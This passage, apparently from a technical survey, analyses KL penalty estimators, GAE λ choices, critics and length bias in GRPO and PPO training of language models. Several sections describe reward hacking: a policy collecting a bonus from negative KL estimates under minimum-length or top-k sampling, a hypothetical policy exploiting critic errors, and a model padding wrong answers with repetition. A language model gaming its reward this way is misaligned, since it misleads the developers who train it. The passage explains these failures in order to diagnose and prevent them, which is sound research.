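These are relative gains, so 6.21% would raise an accuracy of 60% to 63.7%. Qwen gained more on the unfamiliar subjects and Llama gained more on mathematics, so the results do not show that a correct gradient mainly helps a model generalize.

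Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient. When Shah and colleagues tried this with Qwen at β = 0.1 for 150 steps, it performed better than K3 in the loss alone. It had the best results on the science questions, while K1 in the reward was best on mathematics. The weakness of K3 in the loss therefore comes from the missing gradient term, not from the K3 formula itself.

However, the missing term changes several things at once. K3 in the loss uses a different direction of divergence, ignores later tokens and can penalize with a different strength at the same β. Smaller values of β gave better scores, so a penalty could score better just because it is weaker. On a code-reasoning task with a third model, training without any penalty did best. Shah and colleagues also measured the forward divergence and the randomness of the policies' choices, and concluded that neither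 directly explained the gap in accuracy.

The penalty was more useful when the answers came from outdated versions of the policy. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, training was unstable without a penalty, and adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss stabilized it. No combination of estimator and placement gives an exact gradient in that setting, so the reason to use a penalty there is that it stabilized training in practice.

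These failures all look like optimization failures rather than specification gaming, because the policy does badly on both parts of its objective. The checker's score fell when training collapsed, and in the two-token example, putting K3 in the reward increases the divergence it should reduce.

### A different direction of divergence

Using K3 in the loss also changes the policy that training would converge to. Tang and Munos derive this policy by treating each answer as a single choice. An exact reverse penalty gives the policy used to derive DPO, which is proportional to π_ref exp(*r*/β). The forward penalty instead gives each answer a probability of βπ_ref/(*c* − *r*), where the constant *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

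Suppose the reference policy gives one answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 1 and all others 0. At β = 0.5, the trained policy can give that answer 7% of the time under the reverse penalty and 51% under the forward penalty. At β = 0.1, it can give it 99.6% of the time under the reverse penalty and 90% under the forward penalty. If the answer scores well only because of a quirk in the reward model, the choice of estimator can matter a lot, but neither direction is always safer.

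Liu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how strongly each formula pushes on a sampled token. If a token has become 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, the coefficient is 4.6 for K1 in the reward and 0.99 for K3 in the loss, where it can never exceed 1. If the token has become 100 times less likely, the coefficients are −4.6 and −99. K3 in the loss therefore corrects overuse of a token only weakly, but corrects a large drop in its probability very strongly.

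The difference is small when the two policies are close. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with β = 0.001, and K3 in the loss gave about the same reward for a given divergence as a correct token-level gradient. They then had an 8-billion-parameter model imitate one with 70 billion parameters, so the divergence was large from the start. K3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. The correct token-level gradient reduced it more, and the whole-answer gradient reduced it the most, especially after they lowered the noise in that gradient.

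### Whether a loss can match K1 in the reward

Liu and colleagues prove that K1 in the reward has the same expected gradient as a third estimator, K2 = ½(log *w*)², in the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, relies on this equivalence when it advises developers to put the penalty in the reward. It attributes an error in nearly every implementation of GRPO to K3 in the loss.

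The proof treats the whole answer as one action. Let ℓₜ be the log-ratio of token *t*, so that K1 for the answer is the sum of the ℓₜ. Squaring that sum and squaring each token separately give different gradients:

$$\nabla\,\tfrac12\Big(\sum_t \ell_t\Big)^2 = \sum_t\Big(\sum_s \ell_s\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

$$\nabla\sum_t \tfrac12\,\ell_t^2 = \sum_t \ell_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

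The first line is the whole-answer gradient, which includes a token's effect on later divergence. The second line omits that effect. In the two-token language, the first gives the exact value of 0.163, while the second gives 0.222. The equivalence therefore holds for the sequence-level gradient only if the code sums the log-ratios before squaring. If it squares each token's log-ratio separately, as a token-level loss does, the result matches a K1 penalty that penalizes each token only for its own log-ratio.

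Liu and colleagues tested the loss versions on mathematics with β = 0.5, much higher than the value that worked best for Shah and colleagues. They generated new answers for every update. The table gives average scores, in percent, on mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks.

| | Mathematics, 7B model | General, 7B model | Mathematics, 1.5B model | General, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
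| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| K1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| K2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| K3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

K1 in the loss behaved much like no penalty, although late in training the 7-billion-parameter model drifted further from its reference policy with K1 than with no penalty. K2 kept that model closer to the reference policy than K3 did, but the model scored slightly lower with K2. This is expected when the checker is reliable, because a penalty that works well also prevents useful changes. Benchmark scores in such experiments are a poor measure of how well a penalty would protect against a faulty reward model.

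### Long answers and group normalization

*EMA Policy Gradient* rejects the advice to put the penalty in the reward when answers are long and the reward is reliable. It recommends a token-level penalty in the loss, so that later divergence does not count against a token. It also repairs K3 by multiplying it by the ratio of the policy's probability for the token to a frozen copy of that probability. The ratio equals 1, so the estimate doesn't change, but differentiating it adds the missing term for that token. In the two-token example, the repaired version would give 0.222, which has the right direction but still ignores later divergence.

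The paper's evidence comes from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an earlier method with a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6% over seven datasets, while standard GRPO reached 31.2%. WARP and GRPO are different algorithms, so this gap does not isolate the effect of applying the penalty per sequence rather than per token. Both WARP and the paper's own method use a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one. GRPO with such a reference policy reached 34.8%.

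A more exact estimate, which compares the probabilities of the most likely tokens instead of only the sampled one, raised this to 42.3% with the forward divergence and 36.4% with the reverse. The reverse caught up only after the researchers added a term that kept the policy's choices more varied. So the forward direction of K3 is not always a disadvantage, even if GRPO's developers did not choose it deliberately.

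GRPO has another problem with penalties in the reward, because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. If all four answers to a problem are correct and score 1, their advantages are zero. Subtracting penalties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 before normalizing changes the advantages to 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Penalties a tenth as large would give the same advantages, so β no longer controls the penalty's strength in such a group. The policy gets a full-sized update that favors whichever correct answer has the lowest log-ratio.

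Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the general form of this distortion in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. When answers score 0 or 1, normalization makes GRPO maximize 2 arcsin √*p* instead of the success rate *p*. The weight on the reward is then 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 2 for a problem that the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one that it solves 99% of the time. Normalization also rescales a penalty mixed into the reward by this factor, although the intended objective does not.

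Their remedy first computes the advantage from the checker's score, then subtracts, for each token, β times the sum of that token's log-ratio and all later ones. The penalty then accounts again for each token's effect on later divergence, without changing how the answers in a group rank against each other, and the method needs no critic. In their main test with a large model, it raised the chance that at least one of 16 answers to a mathematics problem was correct, and it kept the policy closer to the reference policy than the usual penalties in the loss did. Shah and colleagues did not have the normalization problem because their algorithm subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the standard deviation.

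### Collecting a bonus from negative KL

A wrong penalty can also act as a reward that the policy learns to collect. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, part of the documentation for the training library TRL, warns that some text-generation settings can make the estimated KL divergence negative. The reward in TRL's PPO training is *r* − β × KL, so a negative estimate increases the reward.

One such setting is a minimum length. Until the answer reaches it, the generating program excludes the EOS token and draws one of the others, however improbable. But the penalty uses the policy's original probabilities, which still include EOS. If the policy puts nearly all its probability on EOS, the program has to draw a token that the policy made very improbable.

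Suppose a forced token has a log-probability of −6 under the policy and −2 under the reference policy (probabilities of 0.25% and 13.5%). K1 is −6 − (−2) = −4. With β = 0.1, the penalty term is −0.1 × (−4) = +0.4. If the minimum length forces 50 such tokens, the bonus is 50 × 0.4 = 20. If the reward model's scores for good and bad answers differ by one or two points, the bonus increases the reward much more than a better answer would.

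Two copies of the FAQ disagree about which tokens the policy makes unlikely. In Hugging Face's documentation, the policy gives EOS a very low probability and the other tokens very high ones, while the passage quoted in a forum thread, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, has these reversed. The arithmetic supports the forum version. If the log-probabilities were −2 under the policy and −6 under the reference policy, the penalty on the 50 tokens would lower the reward by 20 instead of raising it by 20. Lowering the probability of EOS would not produce a bonus either, because the freed probability would go to the other tokens and raise their log-ratios on average.

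A KL divergence cannot be negative, but K1 estimates it only if the tokens come from the policy. If they come from another distribution *q*, the average of K1 is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The second term is zero when *q* and π are the same. Otherwise the policy can lower its penalty without limit by moving away from *q*, the distribution the program samples from. Under a minimum length, *q* is the policy with EOS removed and the other probabilities scaled up to add to 1. Raising the probability of EOS to about 98% lowers every other token's log-probability by 4.

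If all the other tokens become less likely by the same factor, removing EOS and rescaling restores their original probabilities, so the policy can write exactly what the reference policy would have written under the same rule, collect 20 points and stop as soon as the program allows it. If the reference policy had a 1% probability of stopping there, the penalty for the final EOS token is only about 0.46.

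PPO would have to learn to exploit this bonus indirectly. It treats each K1 value as a fixed number, so a +0.4 bonus directly makes the forced token more likely, which shrinks the bonus. But each token's return also includes the bonuses that come after it. A token therefore has a higher return if it leads to text where the policy is likely to stop and the reference policy is not, such as a sentence that could end the answer early. Penalizing each token only for its own log-ratio would remove this incentive.

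Hugging Face also warns about top-*k* sampling, in which the program draws only from the *k* most likely tokens. A policy that spreads its probability more evenly makes those tokens less likely than they are under the reference policy, but the program still selects them. The forum version also describes a problem with batched generation, in which the program writes several answers at once and fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens. Unless the code excludes these tokens from the penalty, the policy can earn a bonus by making them improbable.

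The FAQ recommends turning off the minimum length and the sampling limits, so that the program samples from the policy's full distribution. Hugging Face says problems are rare with those settings. The FAQ also suggests monitoring the estimated divergence and keeping it between 0 and 10. It explains how the exploit works but doesn't report a training run in which it happened, so it doesn't show how often it happens.

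This is nevertheless the clearest case of specification gaming through the penalty. The optimized score rises by 20 while the answer stays the same or gets worse, even if the reward model makes no mistakes. Applying the penalty per token isn't the cause, because summing the log-ratios over the whole answer first gives −200, and multiplying by −0.1 gives the same bonus of 20. K3 would prevent the bonus, since a log-ratio of −4 gives a K3 of 49.6 and a penalty of almost 5 per token. But K3 would have to be in the loss, because putting it in the reward made training collapse.

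### How the divergence is spread over an answer

Developers usually monitor the penalty as one total per answer. The sample code in Lambert's textbook, for example, adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens under each model and subtracts one sum from the other. A total of 10 over 500 tokens could come from a log-ratio of 0.02 at every token, or from a log-ratio of 2 at each of the first four tokens and about 0.004 at each of the rest. Both answers incur the same penalty, but in the second case the opening is nearly 3,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy.

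Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found a pattern closer to the second case. They measured how far a Llama 3 model trained with several rounds of DPO diverged from its reference policy on 1,000 instructions, using 1,000 sampled tokens to estimate the divergence at each position. The divergence was high for the early tokens and much lower later. Having the DPO-trained model write only the opening and the reference policy write the rest gave a better balance of reward and divergence than blending the two models at every token.

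Preferences between answers also seem to depend heavily on the opening. Qi and colleagues cut every answer in four preference datasets to its first 40% and trained reward models on the shortened answers. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, changed by between −2.0 and +3.8 points compared with training on full answers. When they kept only the first quarter of each answer, accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points. One of the datasets contained answers written by people, so the pattern does not come only from the way language models write.

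Large changes to the first tokens can be sensible under the penalty. In the token-level derivation of DPO, a token's log-ratio under the best policy depends on how much the token raises the answer's expected reward. If the first words decide whether the model refuses a request or follows it, most of the divergence belongs there. But a policy would show the same pattern if it had learned to write openings that a flawed reward model scores too highly. Qi and colleagues worry about this kind of shallow alignment, which improves benchmark results without bringing the full answer closer to what people want. They measured divergence in only one DPO-trained model, so the pattern may differ after PPO or GRPO.

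Summing the log-ratios can also hide changes that cancel. If four opening tokens each have a log-ratio of 2 and two forced tokens each have a log-ratio of −4, the sum is zero. Plotting the average log-ratio by position would reveal both the changed opening and the forced tokens.

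## Per-token value estimates when the reward comes only at the end

PPO applies its KL penalty at every token, but the score is added only at the last one. To evaluate an early token, the algorithm has to propagate the score back through the whole answer. How much the score affects the early token's estimate depends on λ and on the critic. If the critic is inaccurate, that estimate can reflect the nearby penalties and almost none of the score.

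### How far a final reward travels

GAE starts from the surprise at each token, which is the reward there plus the change in the critic's prediction *V*. The advantage adds up the surprises from that token to the end, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ per token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Here *s*ₜ is the prompt plus all tokens before token *t*, there is no discounting, and *V* is 0 once the answer has ended. A reward at the last token *T* therefore counts toward the estimate for token *t* with a weight of λ^(*T* − *t*), and a KL penalty at any later token *k* has a weight of λ^(*k* − *t*).

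| Distance in tokens | Weight, λ = 0.95 | Weight, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Suppose β = 0.05 and the average log-ratio is 0.02, so the average penalty is 0.001 per token. At λ = 0.95, the penalties on a token and the tokens after it lower its advantage by about 0.02. A final score of 1 raises the token's advantage by less than 0.02 if the score is more than 76 tokens away.

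The critic can make up the difference. Collecting the terms of the formula by state gives

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l r_{t+l} + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}V(s_{t+l}) - V(s_t)$$

The middle term is a weighted average of the critic's predictions for the text that follows the token. At λ = 0.95, most of the weight falls on the next 20 tokens or so. If these predictions are exact, they include the expected score and the expected later penalties, so the advantage is correct on average for any λ. A step that cuts the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.4 gets an advantage of about −0.3, however far it is from the end of the answer.

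If the critic predicts 0.5 for every partial answer, the bad step doesn't change its prediction. If the answer ends 1,000 tokens later and is correct, the final prediction error adds only 0.5 × 5 × 10⁻²³ to the step's advantage estimate, while KL penalties on nearby tokens still count almost in full.

An error in *V*(*s*ₜ) only adds noise, as with any baseline. Errors in the value predictions for later text are worse because they introduce bias, which can make one token look better than another. When λ = 1, the later predictions drop out of the estimate, which removes this bias.

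The decay also slows the critic's learning. Its usual training target for *s*ₜ is *A*ₜ + *V*(*s*ₜ), which equals the weighted rewards plus the critic's later predictions. Early in a long answer, the final reward has so little weight that the target consists almost entirely of those predictions.

### Why PPO's answers collapsed

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which usually need long reasoning. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and they used no KL penalty. With standard PPO and λ = 0.95, answers became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy on test problems fell.

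The checker did not favor short answers, so the researchers looked at the advantages. These were most positive for tokens near the start of an answer, because the critic had started as a copy of a reward model, which is common practice. A reward model learns to score finished answers, and it tends to score unfinished text lower the more is missing. When used as a critic, it therefore predicts rising values throughout an answer, and GAE credits each rise to the tokens just before it.

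Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy came to favor early tokens and so wrote less. The formula for *A*ₜ suggests a more direct explanation. If the critic underrates unfinished text, stopping brings a higher reward than predicted, while continuing leads to more text that the critic underrates, so the estimated advantage of the EOS token is too high.

Their first remedy is value pretraining. Before reinforcement learning starts, they freeze the policy, sample answers from it and train the critic on the final rewards with λ = 1. Answer length then no longer fell. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

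The second remedy is to use separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic keeps λ = 1 during reinforcement learning, so every partial answer has the actual final reward as its target. The policy uses a lower λ, which makes the advantage slightly biased but less noisy, because noise harms policy updates more than critic updates. With the critic at 1, the AIME score was 34.3% for a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3% for 0.95, 41.9% for 0.99 and 29.4% for 1.

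The complete method reached 41.9% with answers of up to 8,000 tokens, compared with 5.6% for standard PPO and 35.8% for GRPO. Without separate λs for the policy and critic, it reached 29.4%. That run has the same AIME and science scores as the run with a policy λ of 1, so it may have used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, the 12.5-point drop reflects noise in the policy's advantages and provides little evidence about the effect of reward decay on the critic's training.

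### Adapting λ to the length of the answer

A fixed λ treats short and long answers differently. At 0.95, a final reward reaches the first token of a 20-token answer with a weight of 0.38 and the first token of a 1,000-token answer with practically none. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, therefore set the policy's λ separately for each answer of length *L*:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

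Under this rule, the weight of the final reward at the first token is about e^(−1/α) for long answers, regardless of their length. The paper combined the rule with value pretraining, a critic λ of 1 and several other changes, and removed the changes one at a time.

| | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| *VAPO* without value pretraining | 11 |
| *VAPO* without separate λs | 33 |
| *VAPO* without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
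| *VAPO*, all changes | 60 |

DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, had reached 50 with the same base model. The table confirms that the critic's starting point matters most. It also provides the missing test of separate λs. Yue and colleagues attribute the 27-point loss in that test to the decay of the reward signal.

The paper, however, sets α to 0.05, which gives the final reward a weight of e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths, in the first token's advantage. The 15-point gain from length-adaptive λ therefore cannot come from the final reward reaching the start of the answer. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.998, and the advantage averages the critic's predictions over roughly the next 500 tokens instead of 20, so an error in any one prediction matters less.

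Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested a much larger α. They reused the stability test from the work on DPPO, which trains a small model on 1,460 problems it can already solve, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With DPPO's updates, training was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at 0.99. This suggests that the critic caused the instability, because its predictions at later tokens enter the advantage only when λ is below 1.

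Training was unstable partly because the critic predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1, which are impossible for an average of rewards in that range. Restricting its output to that range stabilized training at λ = 0.99. Training the critic on final rewards helped further. It also showed that explained variance, a common diagnostic that measures the share of the variation in its targets that a critic predicts, can be misleading. With λ = 0.99 in the targets, explained variance rose almost to 1 while training was still unstable, because the targets contained the critic's own predictions.

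With these repairs in place, a fixed policy λ of 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 declined after an early peak. With λ = 1, accuracy did not decline this way, but learning was slower. The length-adaptive rule with α = 0.4 gives the first token a weight of about 0.08 at any length. With this rule, learning was faster than with λ = 1, and accuracy fell less than with λ = 0.99. The training set was deliberately small, and fitting it can harm performance on other problems, so the comparison is better evidence about stability than about the best α for ordinary training.

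### Negative rewards and longer answers

Value errors can also lengthen answers. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO with λ below 1 favors long answers when rewards are negative and short ones when they are positive. They add up the advantages in an answer and divide by its length *T*, which gives an average loss proportional to

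$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)} + O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

where *R* is the final reward minus the critic's last prediction, and ε limits how much the prediction changes from one token to the next. If *R* is negative, the first term is positive and shrinks as *T* grows, so they conclude that PPO prefers longer answers.

The algebra is correct, but the formula alone does not establish the conclusion. The factor 1/*T* comes from averaging the loss within each answer, which is a separate possible cause of length changes and does not depend on λ. The error term does not shrink with *T*, so for an answer of 10,000 tokens and *R* = −0.1, the bound determines the sign only if ε is below 0.00001. A lower loss on long answers also does not guarantee that training will produce them, because the update changes the probabilities of tokens in answers already generated, and its direction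 depends on the gradient, not on the loss.

The effect can still occur without averaging. Suppose, for example, that every answer gets a reward of −0.5 and the critic predicts −0.4 for all unfinished text. The final surprise is −0.1. The EOS token gets all of it, while at λ = 0.95 a token 100 places earlier gets −0.0006, so the update discourages stopping much more than continuing. If the critic predicts −0.6, the signs reverse and the update encourages stopping. At λ = 1, every token gets the same advantage and the effect averages to zero. The sign of the reward matters only because it affects the sign of the critic's error.

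Fatemi and colleagues give a reason for such an error. Their critic's predictions start near zero, and a penalty on changing them keeps them between zero and the true return. The predictions are therefore too high when rewards are negative and too low when rewards are positive. An exact critic would predict −0.5 here, and the effect would disappear.

A test of the argument used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and four olympiad problems that it never solved. The reward stayed at −0.5, yet the answers grew longer. Since length did not affect the reward, something in the update must have caused the growth. The loss also fell, but this is weaker evidence because dividing by a larger *T* makes the loss smaller whatever caused the growth.

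Training on eight problems that the model could sometimes solve had the opposite effect. Average answer length on four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, and average accuracy went from 57.0% to 58.4%. GRPO, which has no critic and no λ, also shortened answers on solvable problems in a related experiment, so value errors cannot be the only cause of the shortening.

Fatemi and colleagues advise against λ = 1, partly because the critic's targets overflowed in a run with that setting. But Yuan and colleagues trained critics stably with λ = 1, as did Qi, Zhou and Lee. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the target at every token is the final reward. For the unsolvable problems that would be −0.5, so something else must have caused the overflow.

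### Separate discounts for a penalty and a reward

A short reach works well for penalizing something that a few nearby tokens caused. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) found this in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that depended on both correctness and length. They penalized wrong answers less if they were longer, to encourage the model to keep thinking about hard problems. With enough training, the model filled its answers to hard questions with repetition instead of learning to solve them.

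The researchers added a penalty on each token that belonged to a repeated phrase. They set λ to 1 and gave each kind of reward its own discount factor γ. Unlike λ, γ changes the objective, so even an exact critic would not restore the reward that discounting removes. A discount factor of 0.999 leaves 37% of a reward that is 1,000 tokens away, while 0.99 leaves almost nothing.

| Discount, correctness | Discount, repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
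|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

A mild discount on the repetition penalty improved three of the four scores, while a stronger one improved only the MATH-500 score. Discounting the reward for correctness was far more harmful, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the model scored below its starting point on every benchmark. It also switched approaches more often, abandoning ideas that did not quickly lead to an answer. Yeo and colleagues suspect that only the tokens just before a correct answer got much reward, so the earlier steps that made the answer possible got too little.

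PPO with a low λ and a poor critic imposes a similar short horizon on every reward and penalty. This does little harm to a repetition penalty, but it keeps the reward for correctness from reaching most of the tokens in a long answer.

### Critics compared with group baselines

GRPO compares whole answers, which avoids errors in value estimates but gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with learned critics in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They trained their PPO critics on final rewards, gave them information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions, and used length-adaptive λ.

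They explain the results through bias and noise. If *c* is the cosine similarity between a method's average gradient and the true one, and ν measures the noise in a single sample, a batch of *B* answers gives an expected similarity of about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise but cannot raise the similarity above *c*. For example, if a critic-based method has *c* = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a group-based method has *c* = 1 and ν = 1,000, the critic-based method has the higher similarity at 16 answers per batch (0.30 versus 0.13). The two are equal at 1,500 answers, and the group-based method is higher at 10,000 (0.95 versus 0.80).

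Training results followed this pattern. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16. At batches of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1, which relies heavily on the critic, and caught up with PPO at α = 0.5 and 1.5. On longer tasks, in which a model works in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. One PPO variant matched GRPO there with about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours instead of 342), but each terminal result comes from a single training run.

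Qi, Zhou and Lee also found that a critic can replace the group of answers sampled for each prompt. Their method sampled one answer per prompt and the group method sampled 16, with the same total number of answers. The critic-based method did better on AIME 2025 with one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the two methods were about equal with another. An earlier critic recipe with separate λs and length-adaptive λ, but without their bounds on values, stopped improving on the first model after about 100 steps.

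A critic can produce such results and still judge individual steps poorly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They stopped answers at nine points, had the policy continue each partial answer 128 times, and used the share of correct continuations as the partial answer's value. A standard PPO critic predicted whether this value would rise or fall between points no better than chance, and its accuracy fell from 50.3% to 45.9% during training. In one answer, a false claim about an equation's solutions lowered the chance of success by 0.99, while the critic predicted a rise of 0.04.

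Their own critic produces one number per token and adds these up to get the log-odds of success. The exact value also has this form by Bayes' rule, because each token shifts the log-odds by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in successful continuations to its probability in failed ones. With the policy held fixed, this design raised accuracy on the direction of change only from 50.7% to 52.7%. Yet average accuracy on mathematics after training was 45.9%, compared with 38.5% for GRPO, 38.0% for SPPO (which uses one value for the whole answer), 37.6% for *VAPO* and 37.5% for PPO. *VAPO*'s large lead on AIME 2024 therefore does not carry over to every setting.

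The near-random step predictions help explain why a low λ is risky. With a low λ, the advantage far from the end of an answer consists almost entirely of predicted changes in value, and a standard critic gets the direction of these changes wrong about half the time. When λ is near 1, the critic serves mainly as a baseline, and even a rough estimate of the problem's difficulty is useful for that.

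### Value errors and specification gaming

A policy could in principle exploit its critic. Suppose the critic adds 0.2 to its prediction whenever an answer contains a phrase such as "let me check this". With λ below 1, the tokens that begin the phrase gain up to 0.2 in advantage, whether or not a check follows. This resembles exploiting a reward model, except that a reward model usually stays fixed while the critic keeps learning from the policy's latest answers. A critic trained on final rewards can learn that such phrases do not lead to more correct answers, but the error can last longer if the training targets include the critic's own later predictions.

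The reported failures look like poor learning. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell under a checker that rewarded only correct answers. In Qi, Zhou and Lee's unstable runs, the training reward fell or failed to approach 1. In Fatemi and colleagues' experiment, the answers that grew longer received exactly the same reward as before. None of these policies gained reward from the critic's mistakes, because the critic affects the updates but is not part of the reward.

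The repetition that Yeo and colleagues saw had a different cause. They used λ = 1, so the critic's errors could not favor one token over another on average, but their length-dependent reward was higher for a long wrong answer than for a short one. A more accurate critic would not have prevented the repetition, because it would have predicted the extra reward correctly and could have helped the policy find it sooner.

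## Averaging over tokens and changes in answer length

The repetition in Yeo and colleagues' experiment came from a reward that explicitly favored long wrong answers. GRPO can favor them even when the reward doesn't depend on length, because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage and divides the sum of the token losses by the answer's length.

Suppose two wrong answers to a problem, one 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Averaging over tokens gives each token of the short answer a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001, so the update penalizes each token of the short answer ten times as strongly. If both answers are right and have an advantage of +1, the weights are +0.01 and +0.001, so the update reinforces each token of the short answer more strongly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified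 this length bias and argued that it explains part of the growth in answer length that researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning.

The exact gradient of the expected reward multiplies every token's term by the answer's full advantage *A*. Dividing by the length *T* has the same average effect as scoring the answer *A*/*T* instead of *A*. In the example, the short right answer then scores highest (0.01), followed by the long right answer (0.001), the long wrong one (−0.001) and the short wrong one (−0.01).

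The preferences for short right answers and long wrong ones cancel if length is unrelated to correctness, because the advantages at each length then average zero, both before and after division by that length. The bias matters once the text so far indicates whether the answer will be right. After a mistake that the model is unlikely to repair, an advantage of −1 becomes −0.001 if the answer stops at 1,000 tokens and −0.0005 if it continues to 2,000, so the update favors continuing. After a correct solution, the update favors stopping at once. The exact gradient favors neither choice in either situation unless the extra tokens change the chance of a right answer.

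### Three aggregation rules

GRPO averages within each answer and then over answers. DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization) averages over all tokens in the group at once. Dr. GRPO, the correction that Liu, Chen and colleagues propose, adds up the token losses and divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length. For a group of *G* answers with lengths *T*ᵢ and token losses ℓ, the rules are

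$$\text{GRPO: } \frac1G\sum_i\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t} \qquad \text{DAPO: } \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t} \qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \frac{1}{G\,L}\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

where *L* is the constant. Suppose the group contains the two wrong answers and two right ones of the same lengths, and *L* is 2,000. The table leaves out the factor 1/*G* and keeps the advantage at −1 throughout, to isolate the effect of averaging.

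| Rule | Divides by | Weight per token, 100-token wrong answer | Weight per token, 1,000-token wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The answer's own length | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| DAPO | The group's average length (550) | −0.0018 | −0.0018 |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant (2,000) | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |
| Exact gradient | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Dr. GRPO matches the exact gradient up to a constant factor, which the learning rate can absorb. DAPO gives all tokens in a group the same weight, but that weight depends on the group's average answer length. A harder problem whose answers average 5,500 tokens gets a tenth of the weight per token of one whose answers average 550. DAPO also keeps a weak form of GRPO's bias, because each answer's own length counts toward the average. If the long wrong answer grows to 2,000 tokens, the average rises from 550 to 800 and the penalty per token falls by 31%, compared with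 50% under GRPO. The bias is weaker in larger groups, where a single answer affects the average less.

Dr. GRPO must also drop GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation to match the exact gradient. Liu, Chen and colleagues derive the gradient from the expected reward and find that it includes no division by answer length or standard deviation. They keep the subtraction of the group's mean reward. Including the answer's own reward in this mean only scales the advantages, by 15/16 in a group of 16.

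The length bias is older than GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divided the loss by the answer's length, although the PPO objective does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where developers pack text into sequences of equal length, so averaging is harmless.

### Testing Dr. GRPO

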